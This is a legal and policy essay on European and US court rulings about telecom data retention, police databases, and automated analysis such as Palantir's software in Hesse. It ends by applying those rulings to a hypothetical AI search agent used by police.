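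The argument that data retention deters people from communicating is less well supported. In 2014 the Court said only that an effect on people's use of their phones was "not inconceivable", and its later, firmer statements also rest on reasoning rather than measurements.

### The cases from 2014 to 2022

*Digital Rights Ireland* concerned a 2006 EU directive that required member states to make companies keep metadata for six months to two years. An Irish campaign group challenged the directive on the basis that the group owned a mobile phone. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 people brought similar cases.

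The Court declared the directive invalid, though it accepted that the data could help solve serious crimes. The storage covered practically the whole population of Europe, including people without even a remote link to serious crime and people with a duty of professional secrecy. The directive did not require a court or another independent body to approve access. It also gave no objective criteria for choosing a retention period between six months and two years, and did not distinguish between more and less useful types of data.

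*Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) established that stricter rules on access would not save a national law requiring companies to keep everyone's data. Governments could hope otherwise after the 2014 judgment because the Court had listed several faults. The day after that judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 had announced that it would stop keeping the data, and its regulator had ordered it to start again. In Britain, the MP Tom Watson and others had challenged an act that let the home secretary order storage for up to a year.

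The Court ruled that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime (Mildebrath and González Vidal, *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, European Parliament, 2025). Governments could still order targeted retention to fight serious crime. Companies would have to destroy the data irreversibly at the end of the retention period, and the authorities would have to notify people whose data they had accessed, once doing so would no longer endanger an investigation.

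Several governments complained that they had lost a tool for protecting national security. In *La Quadrature du Net I* (2020), which began with challenges to French and Belgian laws, the Court allowed a limited exception. A state may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, but the government can extend it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must be able to check that the threat exists.

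The same day, the Court decided a British case about companies that had to pass such data to the intelligence agencies. It ruled that even national security does not justify sending the agencies everyone's data, according to its press release *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring* (2020). An agency therefore cannot load the whole archive into its own AI search software. But a government may, under strict conditions, order the companies to run an automated analysis themselves.

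A commentary in Statewatch's *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU* called the national security exception the greatest victory for law enforcement and argued that it made the *Tele2* principle illusory.

In *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (April 2022), the police had a much more sympathetic case against the ban. In 2015 an Irish jury convicted Graham Dwyer of murdering Elaine O'Hara, partly on phone records that companies had kept under a two-year retention law, which Dwyer challenged. O'Hara had disappeared in August 2012, and a dog walker found her remains nearly thirteen months later.

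The Court held that investigating crime, even murder, does not justify keeping everyone's traffic and location data. It reasoned that crime is a general and permanent risk, whereas a threat to national security requires sufficiently concrete circumstances. It also held that a police officer is not independent enough to approve access to the data. National law largely determines whether a trial court can use unlawfully retained evidence, and the Irish courts upheld Dwyer's conviction despite the judgment.

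Five months later, *SpaceNet* concerned a German law with short retention periods and unusually strong safeguards. Companies had to keep location data for four weeks and most other metadata for ten. They could not keep data on emails or the websites people visited. They had to encrypt the data, store them separately, have two authorised people take part in every access, and log each one. About 1,300 organisations, such as telephone counselling services, were exempt, but lawyers, doctors and journalists were not.

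The Court still found that the law went too far. It held that data kept for even these short periods could allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives, and that safeguards on access cannot remedy the interference that storing the data causes.

Four weeks of location data are enough to reveal a person's home, workplace and place of worship, so a short retention period does little to hide habits, though it does much more to hide rare events. The person in the earlier example writes to a dissident abroad once every two years on average. The chance that the archive holds a record of such a message is 63 per cent if data are kept for two years and 9 per cent if they are kept for ten weeks. The Court considers how long data are stored, but a government cannot make general retention for fighting crime lawful by shortening the period. The case law therefore gives a government determined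 to keep everyone's data little reason to choose ten weeks over a year.

### HADOPI and watertight separation

HADOPI is a French scheme against illegal file sharing, named after the agency that ran it. Copyright holders report the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) from which people have shared their works. The agency then sends internet companies several million automated requests a year to find out who was using each address. It sends a user two warnings, and after a third violation it can refer the case to a prosecutor.

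This scheme seemed unlikely to be lawful after 2020. The Court had held that keeping everyone's IP addresses was a serious interference, because the addresses can help to trace all of a person's activity online. It had also held that only aims such as fighting serious crime could justify this interference, but sharing a film is not a serious crime.

In *La Quadrature du Net II*, on 30 April 2024, the Court held that a government may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses in order to fight any crime, if the way they are stored rules out precise conclusions about anyone's private life. The Court does not consider such storage a serious interference. The different categories of data must be kept apart by a "genuinely watertight separation", with regular checks that it works. The legal journal eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the judgment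 as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach.

A company could meet the condition with three separate stores. One would record which customer number used each IP address and when, another would hold customers' names and postal addresses, and a third would hold their calls and locations. An official would submit one IP address and an exact time, and the system would return one name. The official could not browse the stores, look up every IP address a named person had used, or find out where that person's phone had been. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), an analysis by a network of European digital rights groups, compares this to a black box that handles only one kind of query.

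The agency can identify someone for the two warnings without a court's approval, but it needs that approval at the final stage, because the accumulated information about what the person shared could then reveal something about their private life.

EDRi objects that the Court's reasoning fits HADOPI much better than most police work. The agency usually knows little more than the name of a file, whereas investigators normally know what the person they want to identify has done or written. EDRi also doubts that internet companies currently separate retained data as the judgment requires, and expects some governments to cite the judgment while ignoring that condition.

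Storing IP addresses separately from customers' identities offers little protection to anonymous critics. Suppose a woman attacks the government on a forum under a false name, and the forum's operator gives the police her IP address and the time of the post. The police need only one lookup to identify her, and they already have the details required to request it. How long companies keep IP addresses then determines how far back a government can unmask such posts. A hostile government could also order the companies to combine the separate stores, since all the records still exist.

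### What governments may order companies to keep

The judgments form a ladder, in which a more serious interference needs a more important purpose. The table applies to orders to companies.

| Data | Purpose | Period | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Serious threat to national security | What is strictly necessary; renewable while the threat lasts | Binding review by a court or independent body; no systematic storage |
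| Traffic and location data of selected groups or places | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | What is strictly necessary; renewable | Objective, non-discriminatory selection |
| Traffic and location data that companies already hold ("quick freeze") | Serious crime, national security | A specified period | Judicial review of the order |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | What is strictly necessary | Strict conditions on use, especially on tracking people online |
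| Everyone's IP addresses, with watertight separation | Any crime | What is strictly necessary | Regular checks of the separation |
| Everyone's names and other identity data | Any crime | No limit required | Protection against abuse and unlawful access |

The Court has never set a maximum retention period in weeks or months. It leaves governments to show that the period they choose is necessary, so they can defend very different lengths of time.

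Targeted retention can be quite broad. A government may select people with earlier convictions for serious crimes, districts with a high rate of serious crime, or places such as airports and stations, without knowing of a particular planned crime. Companies can keep the data of everyone who uses a phone in a selected place.

The authorities may use retained data only for the purpose that justified storing it or for a more important one. If companies keep everyone's location data because of a terrorist threat, detectives are not allowed to use it to solve a murder. Without this rule, governments could use the national security exception to build the general police archive that the Court has forbidden. Many police officers probably find the rule absurd, since it keeps them from using existing records that could help. Like any rule on use, it protects people only as long as the authorities obey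 it.

### Advocate General Szpunar's proposal

On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion in *Académie Fiscale and Others* (C-661/24). An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court before the judges decide. The case is about a 2022 Belgian law that regulates, among other things, how companies keep traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches.

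Szpunar thinks several of the law's rules breach EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). The law covers a very broad set of data without making companies separate the categories. In some circumstances, it also lets companies decide which data they need to keep and extend the retention period themselves.

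He then proposes that the Court go much further and extend the reasoning of the HADOPI case from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. Governments could then order general retention for any purpose that the 2002 directive recognises, including fighting ordinary crime. Companies would have to keep the categories of data apart for the entire retention period and prevent anyone from combining them, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. Storage would still have to be limited to what is strictly necessary.

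One of his reasons is that under the present rules, companies may have to keep a separate set of data for each purpose, and the overlapping copies increase the risk of a leak or misuse.

EDRi and the Danish group IT-Pol replied on 20 November. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) accept that the rules have become complicated but blame the exceptions the Court has made since 2020. They would simplify the law by returning to stricter limits. They also stress that the Court has always treated storage and access as separate interferences, and has consistently rejected governments' argument, first made in 2014, that general retention can be lawful for fighting crime.

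Szpunar's idea is more plausible for IP addresses than for location data. A list of the masts that one phone used will usually show where its owner sleeps, even if nobody can combine it with call records or a customer's name. To prevent such conclusions, a company would have to stop anyone from following a phone over time, which would make the data much less useful to detectives. Even a single narrow query, such as a search for phones near a protest, can be revealing. It is also unclear whether separation could withstand AI that links records.

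The Court does not have to follow the opinion. It had not ruled when Berthélémy and Lund wrote, and no judgment seems to have appeared since.

### What member states do in practice

Several governments have kept long retention periods despite the rulings. In 2026, Mildebrath and González Vidal compared the laws of ten countries in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*.

| Country | Compulsory retention period |
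| --- | --- |
| Italy | 24 months for phone data and 12 for internet data; in practice 72 months for both in cases of organised crime and terrorism |
| France | One to five years, depending on the data |
| Spain | 12 months; the government can set between 6 and 24 |
| Estonia, Poland | 12 months |
| Ireland | Up to 12 months for phone and internet metadata, only under a High Court order on national security grounds |
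| Portugal | 12 months for identity data and IP addresses; traffic and location data only with a judge's prior approval |
| Germany | No general retention of traffic and location data in practice |
| Austria, Slovenia | None |

Italy's 72-month retention period formally applies only to investigations of organised crime and terrorism. But a phone company cannot know which of today's calls will matter to a terrorism case in five years, so it presumably has to keep records of them all. Italy's data protection authority has objected that the period is disproportionate. The country's highest criminal court has repeatedly upheld it, partly because judges control access to the data. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *SpaceNet*, where the CJEU held that good rules on access do not make up for excessive storage.

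France justifies general retention on national security grounds. Its public prosecutor has affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, and the French courts have accepted this as sufficient. French law also seems to let investigators "freeze" data that companies have kept for national security and use them to investigate crimes, although the CJEU has ruled against such use. Berthélémy and Lund write that national security retention has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark. The CJEU meant the national security exception for unusual situations, but it did not limit the number of renewals, and a government can nearly always point to a threat of terrorism.

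Targeted retention can become as broad as keeping everyone's data. According to Berthélémy and Lund, Belgium selects areas by criteria that cover almost the whole country. The Belgian Constitutional Court approved that part of Belgium's retention law in 2024, so the CJEU will not examine it in the present case.

National courts have sometimes been stricter. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, the Municipal Court in Prague ruled in favour of the journalist Jan Cibulka, who had demanded that the Czech state apologise for collecting information about his movements and contacts. The dispute had lasted more than four years. Such a judgment can help end a retention law, but an apology alone does not delete any records.

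About half of the member states have brought their laws closer to the Court's requirements, and Germany has had no working system of general retention since 2010, as Mildebrath and González Vidal report. But France and Italy show that governments can keep large archives for years while they argue about what a ruling means, even in countries with independent courts.

### Whether police need everyone's records

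Police often learn of a crime only after it has happened, and they cannot order companies to keep the records of a victim or suspect they do not yet know about. A quick freeze preserves only what a company still has. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, reported in 2025 that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. The CJEU accepts that an IP address may be the only lead for some online offences, including the sharing of child abuse images.

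The case for storing everyone's data for at least a few weeks or months is reasonable, but the case for storing it for several years is much weaker. In figures that member states supplied for a European Commission evaluation in 2011, about 70 per cent of the data police requested was no more than three months old, and about 90 per cent was no more than six months old.

These two figures fit a simple pattern: 30 per cent of requests concern data more than three months old, and 30 per cent of those concern data more than six months old, so 91 per cent of requests fall within six months. If the pattern continued, 99 per cent would concern data less than a year old. Extending the retention period from six months to a year would double the archive to cover about another 8 per cent of requests. Italy's six-year period would make the archive six times as large as a one-year archive to cover the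 last 1 per cent.

The pattern may not continue so neatly, because some crimes come to light years later. Police officers who want longer retention periods point to fraud, cybercrime and child abuse images. The O'Hara murder is also an example. Her remains were found more than a year after she disappeared, so under a one-year limit the phone records from that day would already have been deleted. A count of requests gives such a case no more weight than the theft of a phone. It would be more useful to know how many serious cases depended on records of each age, but in a 2020 study for the Commission, police could not provide reliable statistics on how often metadata had been decisive.

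Police also cannot request data that no longer exist, so the age of the data they request partly reflects the law. The 2020 study found that police most often requested data up to a year old in countries with compulsory retention, and data three to six months old in countries without it. But most requests in both Estonia and Germany concerned data up to six months old, although Estonia had compulsory retention for a year and Germany had none in practice. This suggests that recent data are the most useful in ordinary investigations.

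A 2026 academic study offers the first evidence of data retention's effect on crime. It examined 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 and found that overall crime rates fell significantly after a country introduced retention, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal. The effect appeared after at least a year and grew over time. It seemed to come from people being deterred because they felt watched, not from more arrests and prosecutions.

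If the finding is right, it supports both sides. A fall in crime is a benefit, but if the sense of being watched discourages crime, it may also discourage people from joining a legal protest or talking to a journalist, as the Court feared. The finding concerns overall crime, whereas the Court allows serious interference only to fight serious crime. It also does not establish whether storing data for six years deters more crime than storing it for six months. Many countries introduced these laws within a few years of the 2006 directive, which makes it harder to separate their effect from other changes in crime.

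Courts have generally not asked for better evidence that the data are useful. The European Court of Human Rights wrote in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024) that the value of tracing phone traffic had "not been demonstrated by any empirical data", but said it had no doubt that the value could be considerable. The CJEU also accepts that the data are useful. Its main answer to the police is that investigations can use many methods, and that a government may not keep everyone's data just because targeted retention is hard to design.

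On this evidence, keeping data for about six months would meet most police requests. A longer period might be justified for IP addresses, which are sometimes the only lead, but little evidence supports keeping everyone's location data for more than a year.

### The planned EU law

The European Commission has been preparing a replacement for the 2006 directive. It consulted the public in 2025 and planned to finish its impact assessment by the end of March 2026, with a possible proposal by the end of June. In mid-2026, Mildebrath and González Vidal wrote that the replacement's prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Berthélémy and Lund were still writing about the Commission's plans in November.

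Most governments want a retention period of around a year, and at least six months. Some would like the law to set only a minimum, which would leave periods like Italy's in place. Governments have proposed different periods for different types of data, with strict rules on access, instead of committing firmly to the Court's rules on targeting. They would also prefer to exempt retention for national security from EU law, though the European Court of Human Rights could still review it.

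The Commission's expert group also wants a data retention law to cover messaging services, some of which, such as Signal, store very little metadata. EDRi says Signal's design makes it impossible to keep some of the data such a law would require.

If the Court adopts Szpunar's reasoning, the Commission could propose general retention to fight ordinary crime, as long as companies keep the data apart. If it does not, the Court would probably strike down a law that requires companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, as it did the 2006 directive. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would also have to agree to any proposal.

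## Court rulings on police files and on automated analysis

The EU rulings on metadata concern records that companies keep. Police forces and security services also keep their own files, and European courts have found several kinds unlawful, usually after someone discovered an old entry and sued. More recently, German, EU and American courts have considered whether searching lawfully stored records needs a separate justification.

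### Old political files in Sweden and Britain

The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life. In 2000 five Swedes complained to the court that the Security Police still held information about their political activities. According to the Council of Europe's *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden*, Ingrid Segerstedt-Wiberg was a prominent human rights activist and Per Nygren was a journalist who had written about Nazism and the secret service. The other three had been active on the political left in the 1960s and 1970s.

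The European Court of Human Rights (2006) let Sweden keep its information about Segerstedt-Wiberg, which concerned bomb threats against her and others in 1990, but ruled for the other four applicants. Nygren's file mentioned a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967, and another man's recorded that he had allegedly called for violent resistance to the police in 1969. Given the nature and age of this information, the Court found no sufficient reason to keep it. The other two men belonged to a small communist party whose programme called for revolution, but the Court did not accept the programme as proof that they were dangerous.

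Some of the information was public, but the Court held that even public facts fall under private life once the authorities systematically collect and file them. By that reasoning, a police archive of public social media posts would also need a justification.

All five applicants won on a further point because no Swedish body they could complain to had the power to order the files destroyed.

John Catt, a lifelong peace campaigner with no criminal convictions, was 94 when he won his case against Britain in 2019. Police had kept 66 records of his presence at protests, including descriptions of his clothes and his habit of sketching the demonstrations, according to The Guardian's *Protester wins fight to wipe political activities from police database* (2019). Many of the protests took place at an arms factory in Brighton, where some other demonstrators broke the law. The records were in a database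 on "domestic extremism". In 2015, the UK Supreme Court had ruled by four votes to one that the police could keep them, according to Privacy International's *Catt v the United Kingdom*.

In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that the police had good reason to collect information about Catt but not to keep it. British guidance provided for a review after six years but set no maximum retention period, so Catt had to rely on officers to apply very flexible rules carefully. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court doubted that review was much of a safeguard, because the police had decided to keep his records without considering the extra protection given to political opinions.

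The British government also argued that finding and deleting all the entries about Catt would be too difficult because the database was not automated. The Court rejected this argument, partly because the police had already deleted some of the entries. It did not want states to create databases that are hard to edit and then use that difficulty to justify keeping the data. AI retrieval weakens the government's argument further, because software that can find most mentions of a protester during an investigation can also find them for deletion.

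### DNA, fingerprints and records kept until death

In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the ECtHR heard the case of two people who had been arrested but not convicted. Police arrested S., aged eleven, for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. They arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner, and prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. The police kept both people's fingerprints and DNA indefinitely, which the law in England and Wales allowed for anyone suspected of a recordable offence.

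The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power, which took no account of the suspect's age, the seriousness of the offence or the acquittal. The government produced figures on crimes that stored DNA had helped link to suspects. The Court accepted that the database was useful, but did not think the figures proved that the police needed to keep every unconvicted person's DNA forever. Parliament later set a standard limit of three years, with a possible two-year extension, for people charged with a serious offence but not convicted.

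In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the ECtHR extended the reasoning to a man convicted of drunk driving. Police in Northern Ireland were keeping his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely, and he had no real way to obtain a review. The Court took into account that police could apply facial recognition to the photograph. Keeping an old record can therefore become more intrusive as search technology improves.

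The EU's directive on police data requires member states to set suitable time limits either for erasing personal data or for periodically reviewing whether the police still need the data. The CJEU has interpreted this rule in two cases, with rather different results.

The first case concerned a Bulgarian convicted of giving false testimony. He received a suspended sentence and later obtained legal rehabilitation, which removes the consequences of a conviction, but the police refused to take him off their register. Bulgarian law let them keep the fingerprints, photographs and DNA of anyone convicted of an intentional offence until that person died. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-118/22* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that this was contrary to EU law. The police must periodically review whether they still need the data, and a convicted person must have the right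 to have it erased once the police no longer need it.

The second case, C-57/23, concerned a Czech deputy minister convicted over a subsidy for an association he knew was ineligible. MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)* describes his challenge to the collection and storage of his biometric data. In November 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that the police may use internal rules to decide whether they need to store such data about suspects. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-57/23* (2025), the law does not necessarily have to set a maximum storage period, provided it sets appropriate time limits for reviewing the need for storage.

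Wahl (2026), in *ECJ*, concludes that even indefinite storage is permissible if it is strictly necessary and the police regularly review it. The CJEU was stricter about collection in a French case, C-371/24. In March 2026 it held that plausible suspicion alone does not justify taking someone's biometric data, according to Agence Europe's *Existence of plausible suspicions of a criminal offence is not sufficient*.

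### What a lawful retention rule needs

Together, these rulings require either a fixed maximum retention period or a genuine periodic review, and a way for people to have their records erased when the police no longer have a good reason to keep them. Keeping more sensitive records, such as political opinions and DNA, requires stronger reasons.

A police force can formally meet this test by reviewing its records, yet delete very few of them. Suppose it reviews each record every five years and deletes a share *d* of those it reviews. After *n* reviews, (1 − *d*)^*n* of the records remain. After twenty years, about 6 per cent remain if the force deletes half at each review, and about 66 per cent if it deletes a tenth, whereas a fixed ten-year limit would leave none.

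*Catt* is the most useful ruling on this problem because the ECtHR examined how the police had made their decision. The CJEU's Czech ruling gives the police more freedom and may be weaker in practice, since the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the data. Deletion is also hard to enforce if people do not know that the police hold a file on them. Catt's case took eight years even though he knew what to ask for.

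### The German judgment on police data analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a Palantir program that links police databases, and ran it as hessenDATA. The state argued that officers were missing warnings because information was scattered across many systems, and pointed to the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders police had failed to connect for years. By December 2022 the software was available to 2,099 people, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

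Hesse's interior ministry told the Federal Constitutional Court that three databases fed the platform automatically. One was the case management system, which held data on witnesses, complainants and people in traffic accidents. The ministry said nobody in that system was "uninvolved" in the police sense. Police could also use data from seized phones and from radio cell queries, in which they ask phone companies for every phone that connected to a particular mast. A single query yields around 100,000 pieces of data.

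On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on Hesse's law and on a very similar one in Hamburg, which the police there had not yet used. The court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) explains why analysis can be a further interference with people's rights even when the police lawfully collected every record. Software can connect harmless facts into a profile of someone's movements, behaviour and relationships that did not exist when the police stored those facts.

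German law already restricted the use of data for a new purpose. But the court observed that this principle dates from a time when people did most of the reading, and when "practical limits on the amount of work" constrained what the police could learn. Automated analysis is meant to overcome those limits, which the court considered a legitimate aim that needs its own safeguards. The court thus accepted much of the argument that scarce labour used to protect people in the files.

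The safeguards depend on how much the law allows:

| What the law lets the software do | When the police may use it |
| --- | --- |
| Build detailed profiles or search openly through large amounts of data | Facts point to an identifiable danger to life, liberty, the security of the state or something of similar weight |
| Less intrusive analysis, within clear limits on data and methods | There is an identifiable danger to a considerable interest, or the aim is to protect an especially weighty one |
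| Find only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | The ordinary rules on reusing data are met |

An "identifiable danger" exists only when facts indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and which people may be involved. Police experience or a hunch is not enough on its own.

The third row would not cover an AI system that reads an archive the size of the Stasi's, because no police force could realistically have obtained the same results by hand.

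The court also explained what makes a search more intrusive. Searching for matches to a known suspect's name is the least intrusive form. A search is more intrusive if it names nobody, looks for statistical oddities, or runs through many linked steps without an officer prompting each one. Software that rates how dangerous a person is counts as particularly intrusive. The police may use self-learning systems only with special safeguards, and a law that permits analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly rule such systems out.

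Retention periods matter too, because they determine how much data the software can analyse. If a law allows large amounts of phone metadata to be analysed, it must set a maximum period for keeping the metadata.

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set almost no limits on data or methods. The two states argued that the technology could not do everything the laws allowed, but the court judged the laws by what they permitted. A vaguely worded law is therefore still open to scrutiny even if its drafters never imagined today's language models.

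The court struck down Hamburg's power to use automated analysis to prevent crimes before there was an identifiable danger. It left Hesse's equivalent power in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Hesse had been using this power in about 12,000 of its 14,000 cases a year. The remaining cases concerned existing dangers, and the court did not review the power used in them.

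### New German laws and Palantir

In its judgment, the court explained how lawmakers could write a valid law. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes the wave of state and federal legislation that followed and reports that constitutional complaints are pending against two of the new laws. The civil liberties group GFF, which has challenged the revised law in Hesse, also filed a complaint against Bavaria's in July 2025. GFF's *Black box Palantir* says that Bavarian police are using Palantir's software to search the data of people who have never been suspected of a crime.

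Critics mainly complain that lawmakers have ignored many of the court's suggestions. Bergemann and Kinz write in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (2026) that the easiest way to make analysis less intrusive is to choose carefully which datasets go into it, and that lawmakers have made surprisingly little use of this. When Baden-Württemberg's parliament was about to approve a law for Palantir's software, the state's data protection commissioner objected that the draft did not fully meet the court's requirements (heise, *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*).

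Before anyone runs an analysis, the police can copy their databases into a permanent pool that includes data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that building this pool is a separate interference from the analysis, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods and no conditions for adding someone's data.

Hesse's ministry told the court in 2022 that the platform regularly synchronised its copies with the source databases, so deletions carried over. This is good engineering, but a future ministry could change it unless the law requires it. Synchronising also does not necessarily delete a profile or link chart that an officer has made from the copies.

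The federal government has backed bills that would permit biometric matching and AI analysis, according to heise's *Digital dragnet search*. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) criticised the drafts in August for leaving protection against discrimination, human control and effective legal remedies unresolved. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt has supported buying Palantir's software for the federal police. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig said she did not expect federal agencies to adopt it and warned of dangerous dependencies, according to osna.fm's *German Justice Minister Declines Palantir Software for Federal Agencies*.

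Foreign software could let outsiders access or manipulate the data. But a German program with the same capabilities would reveal just as much about the people in the files.

### Automated analysis under EU law

In *La Quadrature du Net I* (2020), the CJEU considered a French law that allowed the government to make phone and internet companies run software over all their customers' metadata to detect possible terrorists. The Court treated this automated analysis as a separate and particularly serious interference because it covers everyone who uses the network, including people with no link to terrorism.

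The Court nevertheless allowed such analysis under these conditions:

- The state meets the test for keeping everyone's metadata, with a serious threat to national security and binding review, and the analysis lasts no longer than necessary.
- The search criteria are specific and reliable, exist before the search starts and do not discriminate. They cannot rest on sensitive characteristics such as religion alone.
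- A person re-examines each hit before the authorities act against anyone.
- The authorities regularly check that the criteria and the databases are reliable and up to date.

They must also publish general information about the analysis and notify people whom it singles out, once that no longer endangers their work.

The CJEU went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022. Thönnes and Vavoula (2023) wrote in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* that the ruling already counted as a landmark. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the EU's system for passenger name records, the details airlines hold about a booking. Police units compare these records with databases and lists of suspicious features, and the EU directive let them keep everyone's records for five years.

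The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it much more narrowly. The police may keep all passengers' records for the first six months. After that, they may keep only the records of people for whom there is objective evidence of a risk of terrorism or of serious crime connected with air travel. For someone who takes a recorded flight once every two years on average, the chance of having a record on file falls from 92 per cent under a five-year retention period to 22 per cent under a six-month one. The six-month period also means that the police do not need to know on the day of a flight which passengers will matter later.

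The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria for assessing passengers. The Court concluded that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention. Its second reason applies more widely. If nobody can understand why a program flagged someone, neither the reviewing officer nor a court can properly check the decision.

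Mistakes were already common with simpler software. The Court noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false hits when reviewed individually. This supports human review and is also evidence that the reviewers did not simply approve the computer's results.

### Hasbajrami and the warrant for a query

The American dispute concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident arrested in 2011 and charged with supporting terrorism. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami*, the government told him for the first time while he was serving that sentence that some of its evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again and kept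 the right to appeal.

In United States v. Hasbajrami (2019), the Second Circuit largely accepted the government's collection of the defendant's messages with foreigners abroad. It had more doubts about the government's searches of the collected data, because the record did not show what the government had looked up or why. The court described these queries as separate Fourth Amendment events and told the trial court to examine them.

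In a ruling published in January 2025, the trial court held that searching for an American's communications requires a warrant unless an established exception applies. According to EPIC, the judge reasoned that police could otherwise build up a store of messages and search it "on demand without limitation". She still refused to exclude the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

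The trial court in *Hasbajrami* was the first to require a warrant for certain searches of data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement for Certain FISA 702*. The appeals court heard arguments in a second appeal on 28 April 2026 (ACLU, 2026). A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, so the ruling's practical importance depends heavily on this appeal.

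By contrast, in 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court declined to examine each query as a separate search. He considered whether the programme as a whole was reasonable, including its rules on targeting and minimization. This approach can still restrain the government. In 2018 the court found the FBI's procedures unreasonable after a large number of improper searches, but it asked for better procedures instead of warrants.

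The trial court has the better argument, at least for ordinary criminal investigations, because requiring a warrant for the search would make a judge consider the individual American's case for the first time. The Section 702 archive contains messages from Americans whom nobody suspected and whose communications no judge individually approved for collection. Supporters of the surveillance court's view can point out that police do not normally need a warrant to reread evidence they have lawfully obtained, but police usually acquire evidence about someone they had reason to investigate. Requiring a warrant might also delay urgent searches, or make them impossible when agents do not yet have enough evidence.

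### A language model that chooses its own searches

The rulings can be applied to the example of the AI agent in the imaginary town, which starts with the question of who criticised the mayor and eventually produces a profile of Elena Marsh.

| Ruling | How it would apply to the agent |
| --- | --- |
| German judgment of 2023 | An open search in many steps that names nobody would be a serious interference. Criticising a mayor is not an identifiable danger, so the police could not lawfully run it. |
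| *La Quadrature du Net I* | The town could not make phone companies run such a search over everyone's metadata, because there is no threat to national security. |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | The police could not use the agent to devise its own criteria for flagging passengers. The ruling does not directly cover their other files. |
| *Hasbajrami*, trial court | A search for Marsh by name would ordinarily need a warrant if the records came from Section 702. The first question names nobody, so it is unclear whether it would. |

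The German judgment is by far the most useful here, because its reasoning is based on what the search does, whether or not an official typed a name. However, the think tank interface notes that the judgment does not apply directly to intelligence services, although it offers them guidance.

It is less clear whether a language model is a "self-learning system", and no judgment discussed here decides the point. A company normally releases a trained model whose internal settings stay fixed while it searches, so on a narrow reading the CJEU's bar does not apply. But an agent makes up new search criteria during each task, and often neither the official nor the company can fully explain its choices. The Court wanted criteria that people set in advance and can check, so a wider reading that covers such agents fits its reasons better. The German court's description of systems that create "entirely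 new" profiles also fits these agents well.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk under the Act, and also considers many of the constitutional limits unsettled.

It is hard to count an AI agent's searches under American law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), officials describe a query as the use of a "term" or "identifier" to search collected material, much as one uses an internet search engine. An agent may run hundreds of searches to answer one question, and it may search by meaning instead of by name. If it comes across an American during those searches, a strict warrant rule would require it to stop before looking that person up. A judge who saw only the official's original question could not know whom the agent would investigate.

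The German court's concern about steps taken without human prompting is easier to turn into a technical rule. A law could require an officer's approval after the first step, although the court did not specify a number of steps. Without such a rule, an agent that looks up five contacts of each person it finds could reach up to 155 people in three steps and 3,905 in five.

The CJEU requires a person to check each hit but has not said what a sufficient check of an AI-written profile would be. To catch wrong citations and false reports, an officer would have to open the records and look for evidence in favour of the person profiled. At half an hour each, checking 60,000 hits would take one officer about 17 working years. That would help limit careless mass searches, but a determined government could easily afford the staff.

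The rulings also do not settle what the police must do with material that software derives from a file. A court can order them to delete Marsh's file without mentioning the embeddings, summaries and profiles made from it. The reasoning in *Catt* suggests that the police should delete those too if they still reveal her political opinions. However, the ECtHR considered entries that officers had written about a man they could name. It did not have to consider an archive in which nobody has a file until an official's query produces one.

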